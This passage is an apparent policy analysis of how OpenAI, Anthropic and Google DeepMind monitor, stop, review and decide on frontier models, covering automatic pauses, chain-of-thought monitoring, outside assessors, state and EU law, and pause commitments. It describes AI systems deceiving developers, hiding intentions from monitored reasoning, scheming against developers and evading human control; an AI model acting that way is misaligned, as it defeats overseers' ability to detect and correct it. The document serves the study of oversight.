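The August rule still depended on someone being willing to stop the run. Under the September guidelines, which OpenAI was still implementing when it published them, a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. By November, OpenAI's systems also stopped work automatically if they detected that a model had reached the internet. Automatic pauses work at any hour, and they spare a junior engineer from halting a very expensive run on their own authority.

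OpenAI carries out these stops through a central system for its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Because it acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The delay comes from stored copies of permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If the system itself fails, frontier models in research stop producing output.

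Most of the delay comes before those 35 seconds. If the alert and the inquiry each take their full 30 minutes, the stop accounts for about 1% of the total time. In one September incident, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The 35-second figure applies to research infrastructure, so it doesn't show how quickly the company could stop a model that employees are using elsewhere.

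Before employees can use a model in their everyday work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow its actions. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls this step for Astra a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment". Some of OpenAI's tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records from Codex, the company's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Because the replays use situations from actual work, they should be harder for a model to recognize as tests. Lehane does not specify what result would block a model from broader internal use, so outsiders can't tell how strict the gate is.

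A model that passes this gate leaves its containment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so it can directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build AI. OpenAI continues to monitor all its frontier models at this stage, especially for data leaving the company and confidential information going to unapproved recipients. It also applies the same misuse classifiers as in its public products. Employees who use Codex normally have to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user.

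OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, even if it did no harm. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, introduced a voluntary process for disclosing such cases, along with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure. To find the cause, investigators may repeat parts of the training with selected elements removed. 卜 reports that OpenAI also intends to publish its findings after serious cases and to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

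### How firm the promises are

The table distinguishes between binding promises, public goals and descriptions of practice, which can all sound like promises. It counts a promise as binding if the company has committed to it rather than merely aspiring to it, even if no law enforces it. A public goal is something the company is trying to achieve. A description of practice covers what the company does now, which it could change without breaking a promise.

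| Developer | Promise | Grade | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity | Binding | OpenAI decides what "sufficiently minimize" means |
| OpenAI | Safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Public goal | OpenAI is still writing the framework for it |
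| OpenAI | Alert within 30 minutes | Public goal | OpenAI "aims" to meet it |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of all frontier models in research and internal use; 35-second stop | Description of practice | OpenAI could reduce either without changing its Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI | Alignment tests before wider internal use | Description of practice | Lehane calls the tests mandatory for Astra but gives no pass mark |
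| Anthropic | Regular Risk Reports that assess the danger of sabotage | Binding | Anthropic judges whether its own argument is good enough |
| Anthropic | "Eyes on everything" logging | Public goal | How complete the logs are, and how soon anyone searches them |
| Anthropic | Alignment assessments of new models | Description of practice | Anthropic chooses the tests and changes them between models |
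| Google DeepMind | Periodic assessment of a model that reaches the stealth level, and more safeguards if needed | Binding | Google decides how often to assess and what risk is acceptable |
| Microsoft | Models that put human control before finishing a task | Public goal | The code is a draft |

The most exact promises are the easiest to withdraw, which leaves only the vaguest ones binding. This is understandable, since a company that has just built a monitoring system doesn't know which numbers it can maintain. But OpenAI has now run its system for several months and could make some of its practice binding. The best candidate is a rule that no frontier model runs with tools unless monitoring is on. An auditor could check this from records, and OpenAI could keep the rule while changing how the monitors work. Making the 35-second limit binding is less urgent, because a company could meet it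 and still take hours to decide.

The law doesn't fill this gap. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and its Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only in some cases. Lehane wants the law to require developers to monitor for misaligned behavior and show that their safeguards work. If legislators agree, they will have to decide which of OpenAI's practices every developer should adopt.

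### Why monitors need readable reasoning

Most current models work through a problem in written text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is very useful to a monitor because actions alone are often ambiguous. For example, a model that deletes a folder may be cleaning up or destroying evidence. If it has written down why it is deleting the folder, a monitor can often tell which, sometimes before the deletion happens.

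Several of the promises above depend on people being able to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's framework lists human-readable reasoning as one of the safeguards under system oversight, the company's automated investigators examine whatever reasoning is available, and its monitoring of Astra includes chains of thought. Google's earlier framework suggested automated monitoring of written reasoning for a model capable of basic stealth. OpenAI's teams would also find it much harder to clear an alarm within their 30-minute limit if they had to work out a model's purpose from its actions alone.

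A model's reasoning text has to be faithful as well as readable, meaning that it reflects what actually leads the model to act. Developers can unintentionally make it less faithful, for example by penalizing the model whenever its reasoning contains a bad intention. The model may then learn to leave the intention out of the text and still act on it. The monitor's results would then look better. Developers should therefore be very cautious about using the same monitor both to train a model and to check it.

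In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that this view into frontier models' reasoning is shrinking, and that other methods can't yet fully replace it. OpenAI's fast detectors inspect the model's internal activity, so they don't need written text. But an internal signal may show only that something is wrong, while a written plan can show what the model is about to do. Logs of actions will still be available, though they are often harder to interpret.

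OpenAI has responded by measuring how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before internal use. A developer could also test how much its monitors depend on the model's reasoning by running them with and without access to it. If they catch 95 of 100 staged violations with the reasoning and 70 with only the actions, the developer would lose about a quarter of its detections without readable reasoning. A framework could then require tighter containment once a model's reasoning stops being informative. Google's former Level 2 was roughly this kind of threshold, which makes its removal in 2026 badly timed.

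### The missing level of assurance

AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that OpenAI's standard doesn't state how sure the company has to be. It welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use, since the previous framework had only one sentence on misalignment. But it pointed out that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability at any level, so the phrase doesn't specify what would be enough.

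OpenAI's framework mentions a "high recall rate", which could reasonably describe monitors that catch 95% of seriously harmful attempts or monitors that catch 99.9%. If a company's models made 20 such attempts a year, the first would miss about one a year and the second about one every 50 years.

AI Lab Watch also doubts some of the evidence that OpenAI would accept. Testing a model's behavior, or looking at how earlier models behaved, can't provide strong evidence that a new model isn't scheming, because a model that misbehaves only rarely may never do so in a test. This matters a great deal because a single claim can satisfy the standard. AI Lab Watch is more hopeful about claims based on oversight and restricted access, though it expects OpenAI's assessments of them to have serious flaws.

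OpenAI's later practice addresses the complaint about evidence fairly well. The company now says that alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm, and it combines alignment training with containment and monitoring. It also watches models during actual work, so it may catch rare misbehavior that no test produced. For the dissent report, someone has the task of challenging the evidence.

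AI Lab Watch tentatively wished that High capability in AI self-improvement, like High cyber capability, would trigger safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI now also goes further than this in practice, monitoring its frontier models in internal use whichever threshold they have reached, but it has not yet written this into its framework.

The main objection still stands, because the figures of 30 minutes, 35 seconds and 20% describe speed and cost, not how likely the safeguards are to work. Full coverage doesn't show this either, since a monitor can watch everything and still miss things. A safety case could supply an estimate of that likelihood, but only if it has a target to meet. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could support a number like that for an AI model today,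 and OpenAI is right not to claim that it can.

OpenAI could still publish something more modest, such as the overall rate at which its monitors detect staged violations. Its framework already calls for an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, and its red-teamers already test the barriers. If they staged 300 varied violations and the monitors caught every one, OpenAI could say with 95% confidence that the monitors miss no more than about 1% of violations of those types. Critics could then debate whether 1% is low enough and whether the staged violations resemble what a misaligned model would do. The overall rate would give little help to anyone trying to avoid detection, so OpenAI has no strong security reason to keep it private.

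## Deciding whether to proceed, and who may overrule the decision

Once a company has tested a model and prepared its safeguards, someone has to decide whether to release the model, use it internally or continue training it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other member of staff decide together. Both companies' boards can intervene, though mostly after the decision. Google DeepMind has published too little to tell who decides there.

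### OpenAI's advisers and board

When OpenAI wants to release a frontier model, staff first put its capability test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for a slower, more thorough study. If the model has crossed one, the group also assesses a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

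The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the advisers to one-year terms and chooses their chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can act without the advisers, because OpenAI did not want them to be able to "filibuster".

OpenAI's rule doesn't require leadership to wait for the advisers' recommendation, and an adviser who often objects to leadership's decisions still needs leadership to reappoint them. OpenAI could instead give the group a deadline and let leadership proceed without a recommendation only after it passes. This would still prevent advisers from blocking a release by never finishing their review, which a company has good reason to guard against.

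The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The directors also have duties that the Preparedness Framework doesn't mention. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure its business in return for 20 concessions. Under one of them, directors making safety and security decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, considers this concession the most important. The agreement with California also allows the committee to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it.

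The committee can use these strong powers only if it hears about a problem in time. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require anyone to notify it before a release. OpenAI could easily add a requirement to tell the committee, before the release, whenever leadership overrules the advisers or acts without them.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's main decision document is the Risk Report. The company's experts draft it, and colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and this feedback, and both must approve the report. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may do with its models as a result. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of financially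 independent trustees who elect a majority of the board.

Anthropic releases most of its models between Risk Reports. For those releases, the officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must also discuss whether each decision to start using a covered model internally still seems reasonable, given what the company has learned since.

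Requiring a second signature adds a check if the second person can refuse to sign. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer or what happens if the two signatories disagree, so outsiders can't tell how independent the second signatory is.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. An argument from marginal risk can justify releasing a model even when the overall danger is high, and every company in a race can make the same argument. It therefore makes sense to require more people to accept it.

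Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a "major role". If the two executives decide, they can avoid a board vote by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms. Anthropic's rule for redactions is better and would also work here. Under that rule, any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can find that a report leaves out too much.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed deciders

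Version 2 of Google's framework, from February 2025, named three bodies that might review the response when a model came close to a critical capability level: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework did not specify which body would handle which cases.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added a section on governance, but it states only briefly that Google allocates responsibilities across the organization and has procedures for escalation. A GovAI staff member's commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin". The section leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also writes that it may consult outsiders "as needed", but doesn't specify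 when, in what role or with what information.

Google may well have good answers that it hasn't published, since a company of its size has many layers of product review. But publishing them would reveal no secrets. Someone drafting a framework can use the four omissions as a checklist and cover them in a page.

### What a Risk Report must contain

A system card describes one model, whereas a Risk Report has to assess the danger from all the models it covers and explain why Anthropic is going ahead. Anthropic requires each report to include:

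- the threats it considered, and how it chose them
- the evidence on what each model can do and tends to do
- the safeguards in place, and how effective they are
- the absolute risk that remains from each threat, and overall
- whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the thresholds in its policy
- why the benefits justify the risks, if Anthropic thinks they do
- departures from the safeguards it described last time, and safety goals it missed

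If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must also compare itself with its competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The departures are the most useful item to outsiders because they show whether earlier descriptions stayed true. The gap in the bioweapon filters for contractors became public this way. The weighing of benefits is the hardest to check because Anthropic has not set a level of risk that it would consider too high regardless of the benefits. A reader can judge the reasoning but can't show that the company has broken a rule.

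### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI R&D. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review of any Risk Report, though that review may be private.

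The first condition has a loophole. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 because of what it expected from future models, rather than because a current model had met it. It could therefore argue that its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, covers no highly capable model and needs no outside review, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. Anthropic could close the loophole by requiring review whenever it has declared the threshold met, whichever model led it to do so.

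Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. The reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams that depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have a family member, partner or housemate at the company.

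Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers, but between them they see everything except what it must withhold for legal reasons. They assess the report's evidence and reasoning, state where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether any of the redacted material matters to their disagreements. They may not publish confidential information, but may otherwise criticize the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

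The main weakness is timing. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The executives approve the report before the directors receive it, and a review can appear 37 days after the directors receive it. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. Until then, a review can influence later decisions more easily than the one it assesses.

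METR has written the main reviews so far, each covering one section of a Risk Report. It disputed Anthropic's reasoning more than its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the misalignment section, a power the formal process doesn't give it.

Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The check covers only procedure, so Anthropic could pass even if its Risk Report were badly argued, provided the right people had signed it on time.

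### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to their training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organizations are taking part:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
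- **METR** is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** is analyzing the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

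Apollo will publish two reports under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

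The rule about conversations has a sensible purpose, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But people inside a company often know which questions to ask long before any document shows a problem, and the rule gives OpenAI some control over what they can reveal. The rule is tolerable because Apollo has the right to disclose a refusal.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot doesn't fulfill the pledge, though he welcomes the work and considers the partners credible. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

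OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs. That protects its secrets, but assessors may find problems that nobody anticipated when the parties agreed on the questions. An employee can ask a colleague in another team about something odd, while an assessor may first have to negotiate for access. OpenAI could let assessors request wider access during the work and publish any refusal.

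None of the four can block a release. Apollo's four months run until about March 2027, so its reports will probably arrive too late to affect decisions about the models it is studying now.

### How staff can object

Employees may learn of a broken commitment months before any reviewer does. Anthropic lets them report possible violations of its policy anonymously or by name. They can choose from at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record, and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and hears promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic also published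 an informal process for staff to ask whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse anyone.

Staff can object only to what they know about. Anthropic used to share the unredacted Risk Report with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised to share that version with at least 200 employees, while the rest see one with minimal redactions. It attributes the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. That still leaves many potential critics, but Anthropic doesn't specify who the 200 must be. They should include people outside the teams that wrote the report.

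OpenAI handles complaints about its framework through its general misconduct policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers everything from financial records to security. The policy forbids retaliation and tells employees that they may go to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. OpenAI has also had a 24-hour anonymous line since April 2024. Compliance, legal, employee relations and security staff handle reports of possible violations. These teams are used to fraud and harassment cases, but they may not be able to tell whether a safeguard is adequate, so a framework should ensure that someone with technical knowledge is involved.

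Non-disparagement clauses, in which employees promise not to criticize the company, can make these channels useless once someone leaves. In August 2024, after criticism of its unusually restrictive terms for departing staff, OpenAI pledged not to enforce such agreements unless they were mutual, NDTV reported. Anthropic promises that no such clause will prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Anthropic's wording is safer because OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements could cover the senior people who know most.

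### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). On August 17, the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the summary of that report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

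OpenAI denied this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

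The two accounts largely agree that different people are responsible for different dangers, but they dispute whether those people still form a team. The important question for the framework is whether anyone combines their work, because a model that is good at both hacking and AI research may be more dangerous than two separate assessments would suggest. It could use one skill to get around limits on the other. In its reply, OpenAI points to Jain as the person who would notice this, and the Safety Advisory Group should be a second check.

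OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing who writes and who signs the Capabilities Reports. The question is reasonable because in May OpenAI listed a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, but the August statement didn't name anyone in that post.

### What the law adds

Three sets of rules apply, or soon will, to the companies' decisions. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The other two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are state laws.

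| | Loss of control | Reporting of incidents | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | One of four risks that signatories must always assess | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Counts as a catastrophic risk if a model evading control could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Within 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
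| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025; start date January 1, 2027 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% penalty would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. A $1 million penalty won't deter a company of that size from an important release, although a public lawsuit by the attorney general might.

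California counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the model does it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is an unusually direct legal rule about human oversight. It requires no injury, whereas other losses of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. If a model openly broke into another company's computers during a test, its developer might not have to report the break-in in California, even though the developer had plainly lost control of the model for a while.

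SB 53 also addresses developers' internal use of their models, which the public knows least about. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose and report to the state in writing.

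California also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law and their employer's promises, which is a good reason for a framework to cover everyone.

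Neither state can order a company to hold back a model under these laws. The bill New York's legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Of these authorities, only the European Commission can overrule a release, by requiring a company to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or to withdraw or recall it. A recall would not stop the company from using the model internally outside the EU.

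### OpenAI's voluntary and legal documents

OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, differs from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in ways that matter to anyone relying on either.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
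| Evading human control | Research Categories without thresholds | Three tiers for loss of control |
| Manipulation of people | Outside the framework | Included, but exploratory |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Changes | Advisers recommend, leadership decides | Legal staff supervise; two boards' representatives review material changes |
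| Force | Voluntary | California requires OpenAI to follow it |

The legal document is stricter in some respects. It covers much smaller disasters and sets thresholds for evading human control, which the Preparedness Framework lacks. At Tier 2, a model matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". Tier 3 is close to the second level of instrumental reasoning that Google removed in April, so OpenAI does describe the point at which reading a model's reasoning is no longer enough. However, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement risks, and attaches no specific safeguards to any of them.

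OpenAI's promise to halt development appears only in the voluntary document, so the company could openly withdraw it without changing the framework that California requires it to follow. But OpenAI couldn't safely abandon the promise while still claiming to follow it, because the state forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

OpenAI describes the legal document as applying relevant parts of its broader approach. Companies have a good reason to keep the two separate. If every ambitious promise became enforceable, lawyers would advise the company to promise less, and researchers would find it harder to revise a rule that had worked badly. But separation also lets a company choose which of its promises are legally enforceable. The GovAI commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers separate documents unnecessary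 and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision to keep a single one.

Changes to the legal document receive more scrutiny. OpenAI must publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and present them to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. It must also assess the document at least once a year. OpenAI could adopt the same procedure for the Preparedness Framework without making any of the framework's promises legally binding. The coming rewrite would be a good time to adopt it, because otherwise leadership could weaken the rule on halting development and the board might learn of it only afterwards.

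## Slowing or stopping development, and what rivals change

The people who decide whether to go ahead can also decide to wait. This gives the staff who oversee a model time to catch up with it, but puts the developer at a disadvantage if competitors carry on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made their promises depend partly on what rivals do, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause.

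### Anthropic's old promise and its new one

As late as version 2.2, Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a public promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This promise implied a pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready.

GovAI traces the history of an exception that made the promise less firm than it sounded. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for a catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another company had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have had to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding.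 GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

In version 3, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its own list is fairly modest, committing it to maintain its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, publish Risk Reports, and keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress towards these goals but does not treat them as "hard commitments". It promises to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals once it reaches its threshold for AI research. GovAI points out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause development even if it couldn't keep the promises on its own list.

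Safety goals can produce results even when there is no penalty for missing them. One of the Roadmap's goals in February was to develop a red-teaming method that would outdo the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty, and by October the company's automated system had largely done so. But that goal didn't require Anthropic to delay anything. A promise to pause is meant for cases where safety work conflicts with the launch schedule, and it isn't yet clear that the Roadmap can replace such a promise in those cases.

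### When a rival is less careful

In version 3, mainly in Appendix A, Anthropic ties any delay to the state of the competition. What it undertakes to do depends on its position:

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Adopt stronger protections than its own minimum, and delay if they aren't ready |
| Its leading rivals have adopted strong protections | Adopt stronger protections too |
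| One rival has more effective protections, at a comparable cost | Make a significant effort to match them |
| Rivals are close and less careful | No promise to delay; keep to the minimum and explain the risk in a Risk Report |

A clear lead is hard to confirm, because a rival may be using its best model only internally. Clear leads are also rare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. This promise could therefore produce a short delay at most, and it would no longer apply once the company lost its lead.

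The promise to follow careful rivals has a different weakness. If two companies each promise to adopt strong protections once the other has, neither has to move first. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, expects that a company with strong protection against misalignment would publicize it and privately share any evidence it couldn't publish. That would help others follow, but one company would still have to go first voluntarily.

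Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements only if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

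The duty to acknowledge the change is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check it. The comparison with the rival is less useful because, if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards would be more protective. Only OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk would then stop it from greatly lowering its requirements.

Google DeepMind's position is the vaguest. It presents its measures as recommendations for the industry and says they will protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. In 2025 it added that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It leaves unclear which developers count as relevant and which measures it would drop.

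A policy's default requirements matter most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under Anthropic's old policy, as under OpenAI's current one, the strong requirements stayed in force in that situation. GovAI notes that Anthropic now starts with weaker requirements and strengthens them only if others do or if it clearly leads, so the weaker requirements apply when it is unsure. A drafter who wants an exception based on rivals' actions should make the company prove that the exception applies.

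### The case against promising a lone pause

According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification for version 3 is a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so one careful company can't remove it alone and might make it worse by trying. A company with a three-month lead that paused for six months while its rivals continued would return three months behind, and the companies that didn't pause would then set the pace of development. Anthropic argues that it would also lose its ability to do safety research.

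Karnofsky is more pessimistic than the phrase "collective action problem" suggests. In such a problem, everyone would gain from an agreement, but he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a company near the front is better placed to call for a general slowdown than one that has dropped back.

A pause is also supposed to warn others, which works only if the company can show them why it is worried. Anthropic found this difficult in biology, where its tests could neither rule out a serious danger nor prove one. By the time longer laboratory studies finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky expects companies to face this uncertainty for a long time. He fears that a company that paused under these conditions would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that people would take later warnings less seriously.

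Karnofsky's remaining argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He accepts that pausing alone might be right one day, but he objects to promising it in advance, because its value would depend on the politics and the evidence at the time.

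### Withdrawing the promise before it could bind

A promise to pause development barely restricts a company until its models become dangerous and its safeguards fall short. The obvious objection to version 3 is that Anthropic dropped the promise when it was about to restrict the company's work.

The dates support this objection. In February, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the highest thresholds within two years. Less than nine months later, the company declared that its AI research threshold had been met. Anthropic had based that threshold on the old policy's top research level, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. It reworded the definition in April and July. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the old policy's safeguards for that level ready so soon without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something close to a pause. Under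 version 2.2, Anthropic would therefore probably have had to choose in November between stopping and publicly using its exception.

The declaration also supports Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of models it expected to build, although it could have waited for clearer evidence. Waiting would have been much more attractive if the declaration had forced it to stop. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had another reason to be frank, because it made the declaration in a document for investors, where a misleading statement can have legal consequences.

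GovAI's assessment in March was mixed. Its analysts first reacted badly, because deploying a model in breach of a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. They didn't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead. They were also concerned that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep.

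GovAI still thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum investment in its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. It also argues that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Both suggestions are sensible. GovAI's analysis is less helpful on pauses because it only compares keeping a broad promise to pause with dropping it. A company can also promise a short or partial pause that it could sustain even if no rival joined in.

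### Six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic tried two partial pauses of this kind in late 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Amodei still rejected stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

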